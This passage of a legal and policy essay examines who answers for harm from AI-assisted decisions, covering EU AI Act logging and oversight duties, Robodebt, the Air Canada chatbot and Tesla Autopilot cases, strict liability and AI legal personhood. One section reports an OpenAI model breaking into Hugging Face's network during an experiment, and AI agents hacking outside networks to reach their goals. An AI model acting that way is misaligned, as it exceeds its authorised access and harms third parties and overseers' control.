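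- **Article 12, on logs:** the provider must build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life, in enough detail to trace how it worked and identify risks.
- **Article 14, on oversight by design:** the provider must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.
- **Article 26, on deployers:** the city must follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system and suspend it if it seems dangerous. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them.
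- **Article 86, on explanations:** someone whom a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that the rules require a human overseer but nobody says who. This is a little unfair, because Article 26 tells the deployer to choose someone and lists what that person needs. But she is right that a company can meet the requirement on paper by adding the job to somebody's existing work, since Article 26 doesn't mention time. A city could argue that an official with training, authority and 4.2 minutes per case has enough support.

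A bigger gap in the logs is that Article 12 doesn't require them to identify who verified a result from benefits software, as it does for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The city could therefore keep perfect logs of the software's actions without any record of what the official did.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law from the pending changes to the GDPR, postponed them in July. For listed uses such as benefits decisions, they now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The delay does not cover the whole Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments added new prohibited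 uses and gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. This is an odd incentive, since a city that bought its software early would have longer to comply than one that waited. A city can still keep proper records sooner, and most of the cost is in designing the screen and the database, which is cheaper to do at the start.

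### A record that can reconstruct the decision

Suppose the mother appeals and somebody has to work out what happened. The record of her case should contain:

- the data the software used, with dates, and the version of the software and its settings;
- the software's recommendation and its stated confidence;
- what the official saw, in what order, and which documents she opened;
- how long the case was open, and how many others she handled that day;
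- her reasons, including which fact she checked and how;
- every change, such as a first answer she later dropped or a supervisor's decision to overrule her, and whether the payment actually stopped.

In the mother's case, the record might show that the official had the file open for two minutes, saw "94% confidence" before anything else and never opened the dismissal letter. It might also show that this was the official's 83rd case of the day. Without that number, the record would make it easy to blame the official, but including it would give the family reason to question whoever set the caseload.

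Recorded times can mislead, because a file left open over lunch looks like careful work. Staff may also reasonably resent being timed on every case. If managers use the times to rank officials, people will learn to leave files open, so the city should use them only to judge workloads. Written reasons can also become meaningless, because someone with 100 cases to clear will paste the same sentence into each. "What did you check?" is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Why do you agree?"

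The record should also show whether the official used AI to write her reasons. McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors paid to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

The city can't rely on asking the official afterwards. If the appeal comes up three months later, she will have handled about 6,000 other cases since. Even if she remembers the case, she may not know what swayed her. In the Anthropic experiment, only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Running the case through the software again won't show what she saw if the company has updated the software or another agency has corrected the record. The new run might even recommend continuing the payment.

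Courts distrust later explanations because, as Sales explains, decision-makers may rationalise a decision to meet a challenge, even in good faith. If an authority had to give reasons at the time, English courts therefore don't normally let it change or expand them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the new version.

Sales would allow some flexibility for automated systems, because demanding instant reasons could slow them down and courts already accept later reasons in some cases. I think the city should need little of this flexibility, because a computer can save its inputs and outputs in a fraction of a second. Sales himself lists a good audit trail as an advantage of automation.

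### Explaining the decision to the person affected

The mother may not understand even a complete record. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what people like her can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet and the Austrian authorities disagreed about how much the agency had to reveal.

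The court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency thought the explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

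A letter saying "we would have continued your payment if our records had shown that your job ended in the spring" would have told the mother what went wrong and what to send. But the city can write that sentence only if it has kept the data and can test how the software responds when the data changes. If the company's contract forbids such tests, the city can't explain the decisions of the system it bought.

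The ruling concerns decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act will also cover decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output, but it will require less detailed explanations. An explanation of "the role of the AI system" could be as short as a statement that the software recommended the decision and an official agreed.

### The duty to inquire

In England, an official's duties also come from a court case about schools. The Conservatives won control of Tameside council, near Manchester, in May 1976 after promising to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The previous council had planned to end selection that September. The education secretary thought it was too late to drop the plan and ordered the new council to carry it out. He could lawfully do this only if the council was acting unreasonably.

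In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. His department had relied partly on arguments about staffing, building work and course planning, but Lord Wilberforce said those points had been "completely exploded". The remaining problem was how to choose pupils for about 240 grammar school places when teachers' unions were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock found no sign that the minister had considered whether head teachers would still refuse to cooperate if he let the council go ahead. Lord Diplock said a court must ask whether a minister put the right question to himself and took reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

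*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that the duty of reasonable inquiry covers officials who rely on AI. The UK's safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, but the public authority remains legally responsible, so a court can still ask whether the authority had good enough grounds for relying on the software. Huq argues that the inquiry must cover both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How thorough it must be depends on the law that grants the power and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

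The High Court listed several limits on the duty to inquire in *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III. An authority need only take reasonable steps, and it chooses how to inquire. Judges should not intervene just because more inquiry would have been sensible, but only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough.

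The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes a lot to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is strict enough, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the less rational it is to know nothing about the system behind it. Judges could adopt Huq's approach more easily, since it needs no new law. But the mother would still have to meet a standard that is hard to meet, and the duty matters most where an authority has wide discretion. Entitlement to a benefit depends mostly on fixed rules, so an ordinary appeal on the facts would probably help her more.

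The duty to inquire is also easier to meet than it sounds. A city would fail it by never measuring its software's errors. But if the city knew about the 600 wrongful stops a month and kept using the software, it has inquired, and a judge would have to find some other fault with its decision.

An official with 4.2 minutes can't check whether a computer system is reliable, so the assignment rule gives that job to the head of the office. She could have each version of the software checked once and give officials a page on where it tends to fail. That page should also cover the records, because the law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that the source and quality of their data may be unclear when it passes through other departments or outside platforms.

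It may be hard for a family to prove that nobody inquired. Claimants normally have three months to seek judicial review, and they start with almost no information about the system. Where there are signs of a fault that affects many people, Sales suggests courts could require the authority to explain how the system works, because it holds the evidence. He also suggests that courts extend the deadline more readily. Both ideas would make good records more useful to a city, since an authority without them would have little evidence to show the judge.

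### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging gave him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden earnings and the government told him to repay benefits. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but its mistake was similar to the one in the mother's case because an old job counted against someone who no longer had it.

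Officials had previously looked into such mismatches themselves. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. (Six months of logs would have been of little use to them.)

Human Services ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for the legislation behind it. Social Services lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year said no change in the law was needed. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had earlier been told that new legislation would be required and had not asked why the advice had changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding. Australian law has its own rules on inquiry, but Lord Diplock's test in English law addresses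 the same problem by requiring ministers to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision.

Once the scheme was running, tribunal members ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and it kept using the method for everyone else. The Australian government did not concede in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019. An appeal can correct one case, but it may not change the system unless somebody has the job of reading the results. In the benefits office, the analyst should have that job.

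The government eventually repaid the money and compensated many of the people affected. Holding individuals to account took longer. In September 2024, nine years after the scheme began, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The inquiry named two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had both led Human Services. Nobody could discipline them under the code because they had left the public service. Officials still in the public service faced penalties such as fines and demotions. The code doesn't apply to ministers. Australia's anti-corruption commission initially declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

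Several senior witnesses told the Royal Commission that they could not recall important conversations. With a signed approval from 2015 and the legal advice attached to it, the Commission could have answered some of the same questions in an afternoon. Requiring that signature might also have stopped the scheme, because someone who has to sign beneath a lawyer's warning has a strong reason to ask about it. The benefits office should keep its own approvals for as long as it can demand money from a family. Whenever the head of the office leaves, her successor should have to sign again or switch the software off.

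## Settling who pays or is punished after harm

Most of Robodebt's victims got their money back years before anyone disciplined an official, because compensation and punishment follow different legal rules. In the benefits office case, restoring the missing payments may not be enough. If the mother's landlord evicts the family before the city corrects its mistake, they will also want somebody to cover their moving costs, lost deposit and several weeks of lost wages.

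### What the family would have to prove

The details vary between countries, but the main routes look like this:

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Problem for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss | They can't see how the software or the office works |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Lost money alone usually doesn't count |
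| Liability for those who act for you | Somebody working for the defendant did wrong in the course of that work | Software is not an employee and can't commit a legal wrong |
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to them, which caused a loss | They have no contract with the software company |
| Criminal law | A prosecutor must prove a forbidden act beyond reasonable doubt, and usually a guilty state of mind such as recklessness | A conviction may bring them no money |

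A negligence claim may fail because English courts are reluctant to find that a benefits authority owes claimants a duty of care, partly because claimants can appeal instead. Data protection law may help more. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by unlawful use of their data, and each organisation that shares responsibility can be liable for the full amount. The family would still have to show that the city broke the law, not just that its record was wrong.

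Using a private supplier may not protect a public body. The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that the state would be responsible if private companies breached people's rights. She also said that contracts between businesses leave the parties to work out what is reasonable. If the city's contract caps the software company's liability at 100,000, the company will pay for five losses of 20,000 and the city will pay for any more.

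### Answering for a chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied in time, but the airline refused the reduction.

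In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation to the Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal. The claim required proof that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found all of this proved and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

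The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Because the careless party was the airline itself, the tribunal did not need to decide whether software can be an employee. A city could expect the same ruling if its benefits software sent a family a misleading letter.

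The decision is a weak precedent. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada didn't give the tribunal any information about how the chatbot worked or a copy of the contract terms the airline relied on. A company with a better defence might argue that nobody should rely on a chatbot. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Google told a Munich court in May that people should not trust an AI overview without checking it. But it is hard to see why a company would publish answers that people weren't supposed to believe, and the tribunal in Moffatt's case saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

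### A distracted driver and a defective car

Moffatt was Air Canada's customer. People whom a machine injures often have no dealings with its maker, and product liability doesn't require any.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through a junction at 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

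McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction if he had been looking. But the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) also records that the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, and did not sound an alert or use its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled some of the braking by pressing the accelerator.

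Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide whether the design was defective. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains the two theories, which were that drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, despite the warnings in the manual, and that the car did too little to make drivers pay attention. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, but he could unlock it by shifting into park and back into drive. One of the victims' experts said a longer lockout might have prevented the crash.

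The victims had also accused Tesla of negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt had accused Air Canada. That claim failed before the trial because, according to the law firm WSHB, the judge found that Tesla owed them no direct duty that could support it.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million (Hoodline, 2026), making Tesla's share about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

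Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that punitive damages require something close to criminal wrongdoing. The case went to the jury only on strict liability, which doesn't require fault, and the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

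The foundation is right that a defect doesn't prove a company deserves punishment. But Tesla had recorded McGee repeatedly misusing Autopilot and still let him switch it back on within moments, which is at least relevant to blame. The appeal court could cancel the punishment and leave the compensation in place. The jury's split seems reasonable because the driver could most easily have prevented this crash, while the company could most easily prevent similar crashes.

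### Whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024, following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Garcia therefore had to argue about whether a chatbot is a product, while the victims in Florida did not have to argue about whether a car is one.

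In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected both arguments at that stage and let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is useful because a missing age check is a design fault whatever the chatbot writes. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

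In Schneier's view, AI companies treat a system's output as human speech when they want constitutional protection, and as the machine's own doing when somebody blames them. A company can legitimately plead alternative defences, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But if courts accepted both defences, the mother of a child who died would have nobody to sue.

### Software companies that act for employers

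The city can be liable for its official's carelessness because she works for it. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns the related question of whether a company that sells software can be liable as its customers' agent. An agent in this legal sense is anyone who acts for somebody else, not necessarily an AI agent.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. His claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice puts one group at a disproportionate disadvantage, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had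 given Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, so it could count as their agent.

In June 2026 the court went further under California law. Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company in Workday's position is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Workday had argued that it could be liable only if the employers were. The ruling closes a gap in which the employer blames the software and the software company says it never hired or rejected anyone.

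The court has not found that the software discriminated. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday asked the judge in November 2026 to break up the group, and she will hear the request on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. Workday also says the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not.

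The second point is weaker than it looks because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A fair comparison would need the rejection rates for older and younger applicants under both arrangements. On the first point, an applicant can't know whether software ranked her, and she may lose for lack of proof if nobody kept a log.

### Punishing the safety driver

Criminal liability usually requires a person with a guilty mind, and after an accident with an automated system, the easiest one to identify is often the person supervising it. After the fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors first charged the operator, who had been looking at her phone, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and received three years of supervised probation.

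Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash and never faced charges. A county prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The case is the usual example of a moral crumple zone because only the operator got a criminal record.

Her conviction was defensible, because watching the road was her job. But criminal law is much better suited to one person's inattention than to a series of management decisions. After disasters such as the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, Britain tried to address this with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. The Act lets courts convict an organisation of causing a death through a gross breach of its duty of care. Prosecutors must show that the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of the breach. The Act applies only to deaths,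 so it would not cover a manager who knowingly let software cut families off.

### Dividing a loss of 20,000

Suppose the eviction cost the mother's family 20,000, and a court has found three parties at fault. The city gave each official 100 cases a day. The software company mentioned deep in its manual that the system ignored the age of job records. The official had the dismissal letter on file but didn't open it. The court assigns 60% of the loss (12,000) to the city, 30% (6,000) to the company and 10% (2,000) to the official.

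The software company then goes bankrupt and can pay nothing. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the family loses the company's 6,000. Under joint and several liability, each party owes the whole amount until the family has been paid in full, and any party that pays more than its share can try to recover the difference from the others.

| Party | Share of the loss | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
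|---|---|---|---|
| City | 12,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Software company (insolvent) | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Official | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| **Family receives** | | **14,000** | **20,000** |

The last column assumes that the family claims the full amount from the city, as a sensible lawyer would advise. They could in principle demand all 20,000 from the official, who was only 10% to blame, but the city, as her employer, would normally cover her share under either rule. Her contract should say so.

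Somebody has to bear the company's missing 6,000. Unlike the mother, the city chose the company, and it could have checked the company's finances and required it to carry insurance. These are reasons for joint and several liability, even though it can seem unfair to the city, which pays 8,000 more than its share. Some American states compromise by making a party liable for the whole loss only if its share reaches a threshold, often 50%. The city would still pay everything under that rule.

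The choice between the two rules mattered a great deal in the Tesla case. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of the $129 million in compensation. McGee was responsible for the other $86.4 million, and few drivers have that much money or insurance.

### Laws that assign responsibility in advance

Court cases take years, and the parties can settle before a judge decides who is liable. Some legislatures have therefore set out in advance who is liable for what.

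Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to obtain authorisation for a car and take responsibility for how it drives before the car can legally drive itself. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be guilty of offences such as speeding or running a red light while the car is driving itself. That person must still take over when the car gives a proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives it false information, and prosecutors can also charge a manager the company has named for this purpose.

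Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer pays the victims of a self-driving car first and can then claim against the manufacturer. The family of someone killed by the car wouldn't have to prove a fault in the software before receiving money.

The 2024 Act became law that May, but the government does not plan to have the full system running until the second half of 2027. The Act would not have protected McGee or the Uber operator, because neither car would have qualified as an authorised self-driving vehicle. Drivers who only supervise a car remain responsible for it, although their attention is the most likely to wander.

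The EU has concentrated on compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A person who is harmed must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. Companies may remain liable for defects that their updates introduce after a sale.

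Under the directive, a company must compensate a victim in full even if a third party also contributed to the harm. In a case like Benavides's, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the family full compensation and would have to try to recover the driver's share itself.

The directive would do little for the mother. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as missing benefits. If the eviction made her ill, she might have a claim for the illness, but she would also have to persuade a court that software for ranking benefit cases did not provide the safety people were entitled to expect.

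The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue people and organisations for fault. Courts would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's rules, including its rules on proof.

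Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A narrower Connecticut law, which took effect in October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

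Under AB 316, a company can no longer defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm by itself. The law does not make anyone automatically liable, but leaves defendants free to argue that somebody else was at fault, that the AI did not cause the harm, or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

### When nobody foresaw what an AI agent would do

In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an experiment that Schneier describes as poorly controlled. Nobody at OpenAI had explicitly chosen the break-in. Schneier writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed many cases of AI agents hacking outside networks to achieve goals people had given them.

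If liability depends on fault, a victim of such an agent must show that the developer or user took too little care. Victims may be able to do so, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact event, and running a powerful agent without proper controls may itself be careless. After so many disclosures, the next company would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. But this evidence of foreseeability comes only after somebody has been hurt, and the first victims may have to bear their own losses.

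Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only the harm and its cause. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, say such rules exist largely to prevent harm. They add that whoever benefits from a technology can also be asked to bear its costs. This second reason may better justify strict liability for highly autonomous systems, because their makers and users may be unable to prevent some kinds of harm.

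Strict liability can also improve care without a judge having to know much about the office. Suppose each wrongful stop costs a family 500 on average, and with its present review the city wrongly stops 360 payments a month. If officials recorded their answers before seeing the software's, this could fall to 300, but the city would need three more officials at perhaps 4,000 a month each. If the city has to pay for every loss, spending 12,000 a month would save it 30,000, so it has good reason to hire them. Under a fault rule, a judge might do the same sum and also call the present review careless, but the family would first have to obtain the figures.

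The two rules differ more once the city has taken reasonable care. Under a fault rule it then owes nothing, however many families it still harms, while under strict liability it would keep paying 150,000 a month for the remaining 300 mistakes. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability therefore gives people a reason to consider how much of a risky activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it. For example, the city might stop using the software for families behind on their rent.

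One problem with strict liability is that it can reward companies for choosing the more dangerous option when it covers machines but not people. Imagine that self-driving taxis injure five passengers in every million trips, while human drivers injure ten but are legally at fault in only four of those cases. If a taxi company must pay for every injury caused by a machine but only for those where a human driver is at fault, it would pay for fewer injuries by using human drivers, even though they injure twice as many passengers. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the same rule to both, which might be sensible for taxis but would be a large change for doctors or benefits officials.

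Users might also take less care if someone else always paid. McGee would have had less reason to watch the road if he had known that Tesla would cover everything. The EU's approach largely avoids this, because the manufacturer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from a careless driver. This works less well if the driver has no money, but the victim doesn't bear that risk.

The effect on innovation is harder to judge. Washington Legal Foundation argues that large punitive awards will discourage carmakers from adding safety technology just as it is making roads safer. Custers and colleagues accept that their own proposals could also discourage innovation. The evidence from older industries is mixed. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on product research, while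 very high costs were associated with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that a surge in legal risk for suppliers of plastics used in medical implants led to a large fall in new implant designs. The suppliers earned little from implants and could easily leave the market.

That last case suggests a danger in making every company in the supply chain liable for everything. A small firm that publishes a free tool might withdraw it if it could owe millions for an agent somebody else built with it. But an organisation that uses an agent on the internet for its own work chose the task, gets the benefit and can limit what the agent can reach. Strict liability suits that organisation well, at least for harm to outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

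Custers and colleagues suggest a middle way. The law could presume that everyone involved is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care, and could hold people partly liable for a partial duty. Someone who could notice a problem but not fix it would be liable only for failing to report it. This would make the official's position easier to describe, but she would have to defend herself against a family that also had a claim against the city. It would be kinder to apply the presumption only to organisations and require claimants to prove that individuals were at fault.

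Punishment should also depend on fault, whatever the rule for who pays compensation. If an agent harms someone in a way that a careful company had no reason to expect, it may be fair to make the company compensate that first victim, but the company doesn't deserve punitive damages. It might deserve them if it learns of the problem and runs the agent again without changing anything.

Under strict liability, victims can recover only as much as the defendant can pay. Lawmakers who adopt it for AI agents would therefore need to require insurance, as they do for cars, and perhaps cap liability so that insurers will offer coverage. Nobody has long records of how often agents break into networks, so early premiums would be partly guesswork. An insurer would probably start by asking which systems the agent can access and who can switch it off.

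## Whether an AI system should be a legal person

People are held responsible for what an AI agent does partly because nobody can sue the agent, which has no money and no standing in court. Lawmakers could change this by making AI systems legal persons, as companies and cities already are. Paragraph 68 of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence advises against doing so, but in 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed companies that AI would run.

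### A bundle of powers and duties

A legal person doesn't have to be alive or able to think. *Tool or Colleague?* cites Christopher Stone's remark that the lawyer's world is full of "inanimate right-holders" such as trusts, corporations, nation-states and ships. None of these has all the rights of a human being. A company can own a building and sue its tenants, but it can't vote or marry.

Ships are legal persons in a much more limited sense. In the United States, a firm that repaired a ship and was never paid can sue the ship itself. The court seizes the ship and can sell it to pay the debt, even if nobody can find the owner. This works because a ship is valuable and can only be in one place, whereas software may be worth little to a buyer and its owner can keep a copy.

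New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, mainly to protect it. A river can't decide anything, so two human guardians speak for it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical reasons and can separate. On this view, lawmakers could let people sue an AI system without letting it sue them, or let it hold money only to pay its victims, and they wouldn't have to settle whether it was conscious.

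### Personhood as a convenience and as a right

Governments create companies because they are useful, but a human being is a legal person whether or not that suits the government. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces this distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who is credited with treating monasteries as fictitious persons in about 1250. A monastery could hold certain rights, but because it had no soul, these rights differed in kind from a human being's.

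The difference between a company's legal personhood and a human being's matters most when a government wants to end it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that a state can dissolve a company it created but can't lawfully cancel a human being's personhood. They suggest that an AI system might deserve the kind of recognition humans have if it could reason, govern itself, remain the same individual over time and perhaps feel. It might also need a firm tendency to act morally and the ability to keep promises. They don't think current language models qualify, and they neither support nor oppose building systems that would.

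Remaining the same individual is a particular problem for language models, because one model can run as a vast number of copies. If one copy makes a promise, it's unclear which of the others has to keep it, or which a court should punish for breaking it.

Nobody may be able to tell when an AI system has become a person. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) concerns systems that might reasonably count as persons but might also fall far short. Denying them full rights may do terrible wrong to real persons, while granting those rights may sacrifice human interests for machines that have no interests.

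This dilemma is serious, but it has little to do with who pays the mother in the benefits case. Many countries protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons or expecting them to pay for damage. Even if the benefits software could suffer, and the city therefore had a reason to stop hurting it, the mother would still have no reason to seek payment from it.

### From a trustee to an "electronic person"

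In 1992, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum published the first thorough study of the subject. He asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing money for somebody else, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. One objection to an AI trustee was that it couldn't compensate anyone for its mistakes. Solum thought insurance might solve that.

In February 2017 a European Parliament resolution asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. Kurki (2019) discusses AI in light of the committee report behind the resolution in *A Theory of Legal Personhood*.

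In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing model of personhood suited robots. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raised the idea again in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI. It described legal personality for AI as a potentially radical option for cases where no person or company would otherwise be liable, but doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify it. The paper made no recommendation.

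### Companies run by AI agents

An AI system may be able to get many of the powers of a legal person without any new law. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a loophole that the law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki had explored. Somebody forms a limited liability company, signs an agreement that makes the company follow the software's decisions, and then withdraws. The company is the legal person, but the software controls what the company buys and signs. Whether courts would accept a company with no human owner is uncertain.

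The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would run the company's business openly and under supervision, and would record each action. The AIC could sue and be sued, and would have exactly one owner, either a human being or an ordinary Delaware company. A committee would admit applicants to a 30-month trial. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to consider the bill in 2027.

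John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They say a legal identity creates a "defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The money the AIC must hold would give victims something to claim. They expect AI businesses to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if America offers no such arrangement.

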